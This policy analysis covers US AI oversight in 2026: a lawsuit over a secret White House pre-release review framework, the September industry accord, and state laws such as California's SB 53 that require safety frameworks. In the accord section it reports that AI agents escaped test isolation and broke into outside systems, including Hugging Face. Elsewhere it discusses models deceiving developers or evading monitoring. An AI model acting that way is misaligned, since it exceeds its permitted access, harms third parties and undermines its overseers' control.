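On August 7, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the text of the review framework, the legal authority for it and the names of the companies involved, and for the same information about GOLD EAGLE. Protect Democracy (2026) also asked the agencies to justify any withholding in a Vaughn index and, where they could not separate secret material from the rest of a document, to explain how much of it was secret.

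Ten days later the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal to expedite the request and appealed (El-Mallawany, 2026, *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*). Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not answer in time.

Protect Democracy sued on September 1 in the federal district court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order to prevent harm while a case continues. Its draft order would have required the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and release all non-exempt records by September 30 (Protect Democracy, 2026). Courts have sometimes set such deadlines when records would lose their value if released late, for example before an election or during an impeachment trial.

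The two sides then negotiated, and in a joint report to the court on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four things: the text of the review framework, any GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes a September agreement between the parties. If the agreement was to search for and process records, the government could comply without releasing any.

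On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records its search had found, 60 pages in total, and claimed that it could not separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the letter and index, which Protect Democracy posted.

| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
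| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI developers about trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of November 6, and none appears to have followed.

### How strong the exemptions look

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national security. The letter claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, which seems to conflict with what the official implied in August, that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been speaking loosely about a document with some classified passages, or the government may have classified the text after Protect Democracy requested it. The rules permit classification after a request if a senior official directs the decision for that particular document. Either way,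 if company employees without security clearances have received the same text, a judge may reasonably ask why the public can't see any of it.

Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires or allows secrecy. The government relied on the same 2015 act that supports GOLD EAGLE. That act protects threat information and defensive measures that companies share with the government. The act might cover an email describing a newly discovered flaw. But officials wrote the framework themselves, so it is hard to see how the act could cover all seven pages.

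Exemption 5 protects, among other things, legal advice, discussions before a decision, and communications with the president. The draft executive order fits the exemption well. Officials wrote it three days after Trump called off the first signing, and according to the index, it includes a discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The finished framework fits much less well, because the White House has called it complete and given it to companies. The privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents, but in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of a presidential directive on development aid, which the government had circulated well beyond the president's close advisers.

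The government's best claim is under Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. According to the index, the names of the trusted partners come from customer lists that developers submitted in confidence, and few companies publish such lists. Even so, 46 pages of correspondence probably contain more than names. A standard sentence telling every developer how to handle its partners' access, for example, would not identify any customer.

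### What the index gives away

Bot Mutiny reports that the 28 records identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The first record is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI announced its restricted preview of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had said only that it told officials who its partners were, while the press reported that the government approved each one. If the index itself uses the word "cleared", that supports the press accounts.

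The dates also show that officials were clearing partners about five weeks before the review framework was finished, and were still doing so two weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The process therefore seems to have continued under the finished framework. If officials used "covered model" as the executive order does, at least one model has crossed the classified threshold, though no agency has announced this. They may have used the phrase more loosely, since the framework was unfinished when the first email went out.

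The summary does not show whether officials rejected any of the partners that developers proposed. If they approved every name, the review changed little about who got access, but if they removed some, the government was choosing a private company's customers.

The index lists no terms for companies that take part in GOLD EAGLE. Perhaps nobody has written any, or the search missed them. The only record offered on legal authority is the draft order from May, though a fuller legal opinion might exist at the Justice Department, which is not a defendant. The NSA, whose director decides which models are covered, is not a defendant either, so its own records were never part of the search.

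### What officials could release separately

The government has defended the secrecy of the framework as a whole. But publishing different parts would cause different kinds of harm, and for some parts it is hard to think of any.

| Part | Already public | Harm claimed so far | Could it be released alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The executive order explains it | Damage to national security, for the whole document | Yes |
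| Legal basis | No statute named | Exposure of advice to officials and the president | The power relied on, but not the lawyers' advice |
| Developers taking part | OpenAI confirmed a review of Astra | None stated separately | Yes, at least as a number |
| Trusted partners | Very few names | Exposure of customer lists | Criteria and totals; names with consent |
| Procedure | The 30-day limit and joint choice of partners | Damage to national security, for the whole document | Mostly |
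| Thresholds | They concern cyber capabilities | Classified under the executive order | Probably not |
| Test content | It measures cyber capabilities | Classified under the executive order | Not while in use |

Partial release is routine even for intelligence records. The CIA, for example, published a redacted version of a letter from two senators to the heads of two intelligence agencies, according to a Department of Justice summary of a 2025 case. California's law on company safety frameworks also allows redactions. Separating the parts should be easier still for a classified document, because officials normally have to mark which paragraphs are classified. If the seven pages carry such marks, the government has already done much of that work.

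The government's best objection to releasing harmless parts is that people can combine them to work out what is still secret. Suppose officials published the name of every model they reviewed and whether it was covered. If a model that scored 60 on a public hacking test was covered and one that scored 55 was not, a rival government could guess that the secret threshold lies between those scores. A few more decisions would narrow the range. A developer could use the same method to keep its next model just below the threshold and avoid the review.

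That objection applies to decisions about particular models, and perhaps to the full list of participants, but it is a weak reason to withhold the procedure. A spy would learn almost nothing from knowing how many days an agency has to answer a developer, or which office hears a hospital's complaint about being refused access. Publication would teach developers and their customers a good deal, including who may access the weights during the review, whether a developer must fix the problems officials find, and what happens if it releases the model without fixing them.

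## The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, while the review framework was still secret, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of safety promises, and published it the same day. The accord directly addresses AI agents that enter systems without permission, a danger that the June order's review leaves out. It carries no penalties. In December, the administration and the companies set the first dates for carrying it out.

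### What led to it

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Other disclosures followed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into outside systems, as well as a testing incident reported by Meta. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents", a figure that probably includes many minor ones. The Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's four cases all began in a developer's own tests, so rules about who gets a model before its release would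 not have prevented them.

Some industry leaders were also calling for a slowdown. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge on evaluators. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Trump did not share the worry about losing control of AI and held that nobody could slow its development. The accord includes outside checks but does not call for slower development.

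### What the six companies promised

Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company committed to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment", in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
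2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

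The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and said they would apply the controls and audits whether or not any law required them. They acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

The promise about hacking uses the absolute word "ensure", so a single intrusion by an agent would arguably break it, however good the company's controls were. But the promise is looser about permission, because "unintended" refers to what the developer had in mind, not to what the system's owner allowed. If a developer deliberately sent an agent to probe a supplier's server without asking, the developer could truthfully say that the intrusion was intended, though computer-crime law would still apply.

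None of the four layers mentions the theft of model weights, which the 2023 commitments did cover. A company could count weight security among its internal controls, but could also leave it out and still meet the accord.

More companies attended the White House meeting than signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su and two Palantir executives among those who did not sign. Microsoft did not sign even though it had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models. Meta and Nvidia signed, though neither was among the five developers with CAISI agreements in June.

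### What the accord leaves open

The accord does not define "independent auditor." Each company picks its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. None of the four layers stops a company from hiring a firm that also sells it other services, or from replacing an auditor after a bad report.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also covers two different jobs. An evaluator might test whether a model can break into a server, while an auditor might check whether an alarm sounds when it does and whether anyone responds. The Hugging Face intrusion was partly a failure of containment, so an evaluator who measured only the agents' hacking skill would have missed much of the problem.

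The standard is the larger gap, because controls that work "as intended" do what the company designed them to do, which may be very little. Suppose a developer's only control is to read its agents' logs every Monday. An auditor who confirms that this happens could give the company a clean report, even though an agent that broke into a hospital's network on a Tuesday would go unnoticed for six days.

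The companies could close this gap through the standards they have agreed to write together, but Crowell & Moring warns that meeting to write them may raise antitrust concerns. It notes that plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. An agreement on how to log an agent's actions should be much easier to defend than one to delay new models, because a delay limits what customers can buy.

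The four layers also do not specify how often audits happen or what auditors may see. Access to transcripts of agents' work would matter a great deal, as it did in the outside analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion.

The audit results go to the board committee, and the companies did not promise to publish them. An auditor's full report could describe an escape route that still works, so companies have good reason to keep parts of it private. But a company could safely publish the auditor's name, the dates and scope of the audit, and the number of serious problems still open. Without at least that information, outsiders will be able to judge only what companies choose to disclose, as was the case for the researchers who scored the 2023 commitments.

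The committee's independence is also undefined. A founder who controls the shareholder vote can replace the directors who are supposed to check him.

### The December milestones

On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories and agreed on dates. A Reuters report published by CNA (2026) quotes the White House statement on the results. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, appears there in place of xAI.

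| Milestone | Date | Wording | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | December 31, 2026 | "form an internal team" | Agreed |
| External auditor | December 31, 2026 | "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" | Agreed |
| Control process | December 31, 2026 | Announce a process to implement internal controls (Reuters' paraphrase) | Agreed |
| Minimum standards | January 31, 2027 | "committed to having in place minimum internal standards for internal controls" | Committed |
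| Board review | January 31, 2027 | "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" | Aim only |

The White House used the words "committed" and "will aim to." The verb "agreed" for the three December items is Reuters' own, since the quotation begins after it.

The board review has the weakest wording, although the committee is supposed to oversee everything else. Its timing is an aim and not a commitment, so a company whose committee first meets in March will be late but will not have broken the accord.

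The firmest wording applies to the minimum standards, but these are "internal" standards, so six companies could each adopt a different minimum. Press summaries can obscure this. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes "minimum standards for AI oversight", which sounds more like a common rule for the industry. The milestone for the control process is also modest, since a company can meet it by announcing on December 31 how it will introduce its controls, before any are running.

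The order of the deadlines is also a problem. Companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may begin with no written standard to audit against. The auditor could help write one, but would then be judging its own work. The board committees are meant to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so their first reviews may establish little more than that a team, an auditor and a set of standards exist.

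The December wording also differs from the accord's. The accord calls for an "independent" auditor who assesses the controls, while the quoted sentence mentions only an external auditor who monitors "model safety". The December text also replaces "unintended" with "unexpected" in describing how systems are accessed. The companies did not withdraw anything they signed in September, but a company that wanted to do the minimum could cite the later, looser text.

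### Who oversees the accord

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, carries out the government's part in the accord. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads the force and that it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Crowell & Moring names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office.

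Trump assigned the force to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. He has not publicly given it power to inspect a company, demand an auditor's report or punish a missed deadline. At the signing, he had also said he was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety, but he did not explain how it would work. It is unclear whether the force has replaced that plan.

The force's leaders have other dealings with the companies they are meeting. Michael's department has spent much of the year defending its blacklisting of Anthropic in court. If the force finds fault with Anthropic's audits, the company may suspect that its dispute with the Pentagon influenced the finding.

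The force's deadline to report on AI is February 1, 2027, 120 days after October 4 and one day after the January milestones. Its report can therefore identify which companies hired an auditor on time, but the force will have little time to judge the quality of the audits.

### What could follow a broken promise

Even a promise that is only "morally binding", as Trump put it, could have legal consequences under other laws if a company broke it.

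The FTC, which enforces the federal law against deception, was already investigating the AI industry when the accord was signed. On September 30, the day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the probe had been under way for weeks. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents during an investigation, so it could demand an audit report that the accord allows a company to keep private.

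If a company announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls when the auditor was actually its own subsidiary, the FTC would have a strong deception claim. A missed deadline would be harder to pursue, because failing to do something is different from lying about it. The agency would probably have to show that the company never meant to keep its promise, or that it let customers keep relying on the promise after abandoning it.

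The December dates pose an extra difficulty because they come from a White House statement. Company executives signed the text in September, but a company that hasn't repeated the dates itself could argue that it never made those promises to the public.

Ferguson's two roles could help or hurt enforcement. As a leader of the force, he may learn early which companies have fallen behind, and as head of the FTC, he can investigate them. But any case he brought would concern an arrangement that he helps run and that the president has promoted as an alternative to regulation.

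Investors might also have a claim. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are publicly traded, and securities law prohibits misleading investors about important facts, which could include the work of a board committee. Crowell & Moring lists the Securities and Exchange Commission among the agencies investigating AI harms more aggressively.

A victim of an intrusion could also sue for negligence and cite the accord as evidence of what a careful developer does. Arnold & Porter's reasoning about voluntary commitments implies that Microsoft, which did not sign, could face the same argument. Such a suit could compensate the victim only after the harm had occurred, and only if the victim discovered the intrusion and traced it to a particular developer.

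### Whether self-policing can work

Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" because the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed to audits and controls. At the White House he called it, more modestly, "a start".

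Supporters reasonably argue that developers have more reason to stop their own agents from breaking into other companies than to prevent dangers that mainly harm strangers. An intrusion embarrasses the developer, exposes it to lawsuits, and may interrupt its research while staff investigate. The developer also knows its test environments better than any inspector would.

But the companies had the same reasons in July, and the intrusions still happened. Competition to release models also discourages containment work, since each extra week spent on it gives a competitor time to get ahead. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", and Common Dreams reports that members of Congress have responded to the incidents with bills for mandatory safeguards. Crowell & Moring contrasts the accord with the June order, under which the government examines models itself, and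 says the White House "apparently went in the other direction". However, the June review remains in place, and the accord adds to it.

The disagreement is mostly about what happens when safety conflicts with a company's interests. If an auditor tells a developer to stop testing for a month to rebuild its containment, the board committee is supposed to make sure the problem is fixed. Under the accord, the committee could also accept a cheaper fix, and nobody would have to tell the public or the government. Mandatory audits, such as those Illinois has enacted, at least give someone outside the company a legal interest in how the company responds.

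It will be hard to tell whether the accord changes what companies do, because some had already moved in the same direction. Crowell & Moring notes that many developers had internal safety teams. OpenAI had tightened its monitoring when it released GPT-6 Astra. More than two weeks before the signing, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to bring in outside evaluators, and an evaluator may be enough to satisfy the accord's third layer. If either company names one by December 31, it may only be keeping that promise. A first outside audit at a signatory that had made no such promise would be better evidence that the accord had an effect.

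## State laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks

The companies that signed the September accord accepted that it might make sense to write its steps into law later. State legislatures had already done this with a promise developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. California has required such frameworks since January 2026, and similar requirements take effect in New York in January 2027 and in Illinois in January 2028. All three laws require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but let them decide most of the content.

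### The promise in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. More organizations had joined by February 2025, according to the page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The signers repeated several of the 2023 White House promises, including the one to protect unreleased model weights. The main addition was the framework. According to the law firm Freshfields's summary, each company would name the thresholds at which a risk became "intolerable" and explain how it would stay below them. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

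Suppose a company's threshold is the ability to break into a well-defended hospital network without human help. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company has to add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse hacking requests and restricting who may use it. The company has promised to stop if the safeguards don't work.

The UK government announced that leading developers would publish their frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the days before the summit or as it opened, and xAI published only a draft by the deadline. Several other signatories, including Mistral, appear to have missed the deadline.

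Missing the deadline carried no penalty. Tech Monitor reported that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led a scientific report for the Seoul summit, welcomed the promises but said regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them.

### Whom California's law covers

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after objections from the technology industry. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, then introduced a more limited one. Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025.

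AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the full text of the law, which sets two thresholds. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in Biden's 2023 order. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large technology company therefore can't avoid the second threshold by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

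Later training also counts toward the computing threshold. If a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the result is a frontier model. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change these definitions.

Every frontier developer has to publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers have to publish a framework. The penalties section also names only large developers, so a smaller company that ignored its duties would not be fined under it.

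### What a framework must say about security

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. Several of them concern frontier AI security:

- how it protects unreleased model weights against unauthorized changes or transfers, by insiders or outsiders;
- how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, and what safeguards it then applies;
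- how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- how it manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The main difference from the White House and Seoul promises is that California law requires developers to "comply with" their frameworks. If a framework requires two employees to approve every copy of the weights and one employee makes a copy alone, the company has broken its framework and therefore the law. But if the framework requires only "appropriate access controls", the attorney general would struggle to prove a breach.

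The law requires frameworks to address catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

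This definition leaves out much of the misuse that worries federal officials. If a criminal group directed a model through every step of an attack on a power grid, the attack would not fit the second category, however much damage it did, because people were supervising the model. Developers may cover such attacks in their frameworks, but SB 53 doesn't require them to.

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. With each new model, it must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. California is stricter about secrecy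 than the White House has been with its review framework, since a developer can't withhold a whole document just because parts of it are sensitive.

### Which incidents developers must report

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

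- Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

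The first item has a large gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable American model, the developer would not have to report it to California unless the theft led to death, injury or a catastrophe. A report would help officials most in the first days after the theft, while they could still trace the thief or warn likely targets.

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 also fell outside the list. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the state's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the incident. Nobody was hurt, and no one has estimated the damage at close to $1 billion. The fourth item comes closest to covering the intrusion, because the agents got out of an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, but it applies only if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a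 greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion voluntarily and now wants California to strengthen the law.

Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries and incident reports are both exempt from public records requests. The public will get only an annual report of anonymized, combined information about incidents, starting in January 2027.

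Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* told companies that the office had no official reporting system when the law took effect, only contact details on a website. It also advised them to define "discover" for themselves, since the 15 days run from discovery and the law does not define the word. A company could reasonably date discovery from when an engineer sees an odd log entry, or from when an investigation ends weeks later.

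### Whistleblowers and penalties

Employees may know about a breach long before officials do. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, for reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

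Large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for disclosures and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Officers and directors receive the disclosures at least once a quarter, except for those the employee accused.

An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. If the company loses, the court can make it pay the employee's legal fees. But a salesperson or an ordinary programmer who discovered a problem would not be a covered employee and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

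Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a breach that lasted 100 days could count as one violation or as 100.

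### Could the secret federal framework replace state reporting?

SB 53 allows developers to follow a federal standard instead of the state's incident reporting rules. The Office of Emergency Services would first have to adopt a regulation naming a federal "law, regulation, or guidance document". That document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its incident reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer must then declare to the office that it intends to use the federal standard. After that, the developer satisfies California's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and violates California law if it fails to meet it.

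A voluntary federal document could therefore become enforceable through state law. A developer that chose to rely on the document and then ignored it could face a penalty in California, even though it would face no federal penalty.

The Trump administration's review framework might count as a guidance document, and SB 53 does not expressly require such a document to be public. The bigger obstacle is that the framework may not include a duty to report incidents, which it needs to qualify under SB 53. Executive Order 14409 is about early access to models, and no public account of the framework describes such a duty.

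Even if the framework contains reporting rules, its secrecy makes this route impractical. State officials would need to read it to compare it with California's requirements, and then defend their regulation to people who could not read it. A court would also need the text to decide whether a developer had met the standard. Even if the framework qualified, it would replace only the state's incident reporting rules, and developers would still have to publish their own frameworks.

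Illinois requires more before it accepts a federal substitute. Its emergency agency must look for federal rules that also require independent audits, but a developer that follows those rules satisfies the entire state act. A separate, looser bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have treated a developer as compliant if it had a suitable agreement with a federal agency, so a testing agreement with CAISI might have been enough.

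### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature passed a tougher law than California's, then weakened it. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model and review them annually. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how California's wording replaced much of the text. The final law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first offense and $3 million for later ones.

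New York kept one power that California lacks. Under the amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026), a new office in the Department of Financial Services enforces the registration rules and can write regulations, including additional reporting requirements. The office could perhaps require developers to report every theft of model weights, even if no one was hurt, without new legislation.

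Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies annual independent audits as the law's notable departure from the other two. The table also draws on the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) for the starting dates.

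| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Who must publish a framework | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| What it contains | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same topics | Same as California |
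| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours, on the same test |
| Who can check | Emergency office and attorney general, mainly from what companies send | New office with power to write rules | Independent auditor every year, besides the emergency agency and attorney general |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No provision in the act | Protected |
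| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Federal substitute | For incident reporting only | For incident reporting only, with copies to the state | For the whole act, if the federal rules also require audits |

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register and name their main owners, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a registration is missing or false.

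All three states define a critical safety incident the same way, so the shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois require developers to report incidents sooner but not to report any additional ones. The definition excludes thefts of model weights that injure nobody.

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together have created a de facto national standard, because frontier developers sell their models throughout the country. A developer will probably follow the strictest rule on each point, which means New York's requirements for the framework's level of detail, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois's requirements for audits. The standard will last only if these laws survive the Trump administration's attempts to displace them.

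### Who checks the frameworks

Under the Senate's text of SB 315, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To prevent leaks, the developer may require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and copy nothing.

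The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework requirements, lists material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. These requirements close several gaps in the White House accord.

The attorney general is entitled to see the audit report only with the developer's redactions. More importantly, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework can pass easily, as it could under the accord.

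California has started to regulate auditors without requiring audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains two laws that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026:

- AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from January 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, and must keep their reports for at least ten years.
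- SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, in which the state recognizes qualified groups as "Independent Verification Organizations". A developer that hires one may reduce its legal liability if its AI causes harm.

Nine days later Newsom ordered agencies to meet some of the deadlines about a year sooner. His order also raised the possibility of placing these organizations inside frontier companies. SB 53 left out the mandatory audits in SB 1047, but Wiener predicted in February that they could return under the next governor.

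### What the law required when Anthropic changed its policy

In its 2023 framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, effective February 24, 2026, relies more on published roadmaps and risk reports and drops the pledge. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for this exception is that when one careful company stops alone, less careful ones take its place and the danger remains. The main objection is that competitors are usually close, so the exception may apply most of the time.

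SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic removed a promise to stop from its framework. The law requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic easily exceeded both thresholds for a large developer, and removing the promise was surely a material modification, so its deadline was March 26.

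It is less clear whether the law covered the Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and described the older policy as voluntary. The statute defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that definition well. But a company can argue that it has designated one document to satisfy the law and may change its other policies freely.

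If the policy did count as a framework under the law, the old pledge was legally enforceable while it lasted. If Anthropic had continued training a model in January when its policy required a pause, the attorney general could have sued the company for failing to comply with its framework. After the pledge changed, the same conduct would have been lawful.

The law left nearly everything else about the change to Anthropic:

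- It could remove the pledge without asking the state or anyone else.
- Its justification only had to exist. "Our competitors have not paused" would do, and no official had to find it convincing.
- It could have waited up to 30 days before telling the public. A developer could even weaken its framework, release a model a week later and publish the change afterward, although the report on that model would have to summarize the steps it took under the framework.

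Anthropic announced its new version openly, so the duty to publish would have been little burden. That duty matters more for a company that would prefer to make such a change quietly. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic would have taken a legal risk by telling customers after February that it would still pause.

If only the compliance framework counted, SB 53 placed no requirements on Anthropic's rewrite unless the company also changed that framework. Developers would then have a reason to keep two documents, a cautious one for the state and a more ambitious one that they could abandon at any time.

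The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for a company whose competitors are close behind. But Anthropic sets its own thresholds under those commitments, which no one can enforce. New York's law would treat a similar change the same way as California's. An Illinois auditor could report that a developer had failed to publish its reasons, but could not reject the reasons themselves.

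### The first public accusation

Also in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for such models, to prevent them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

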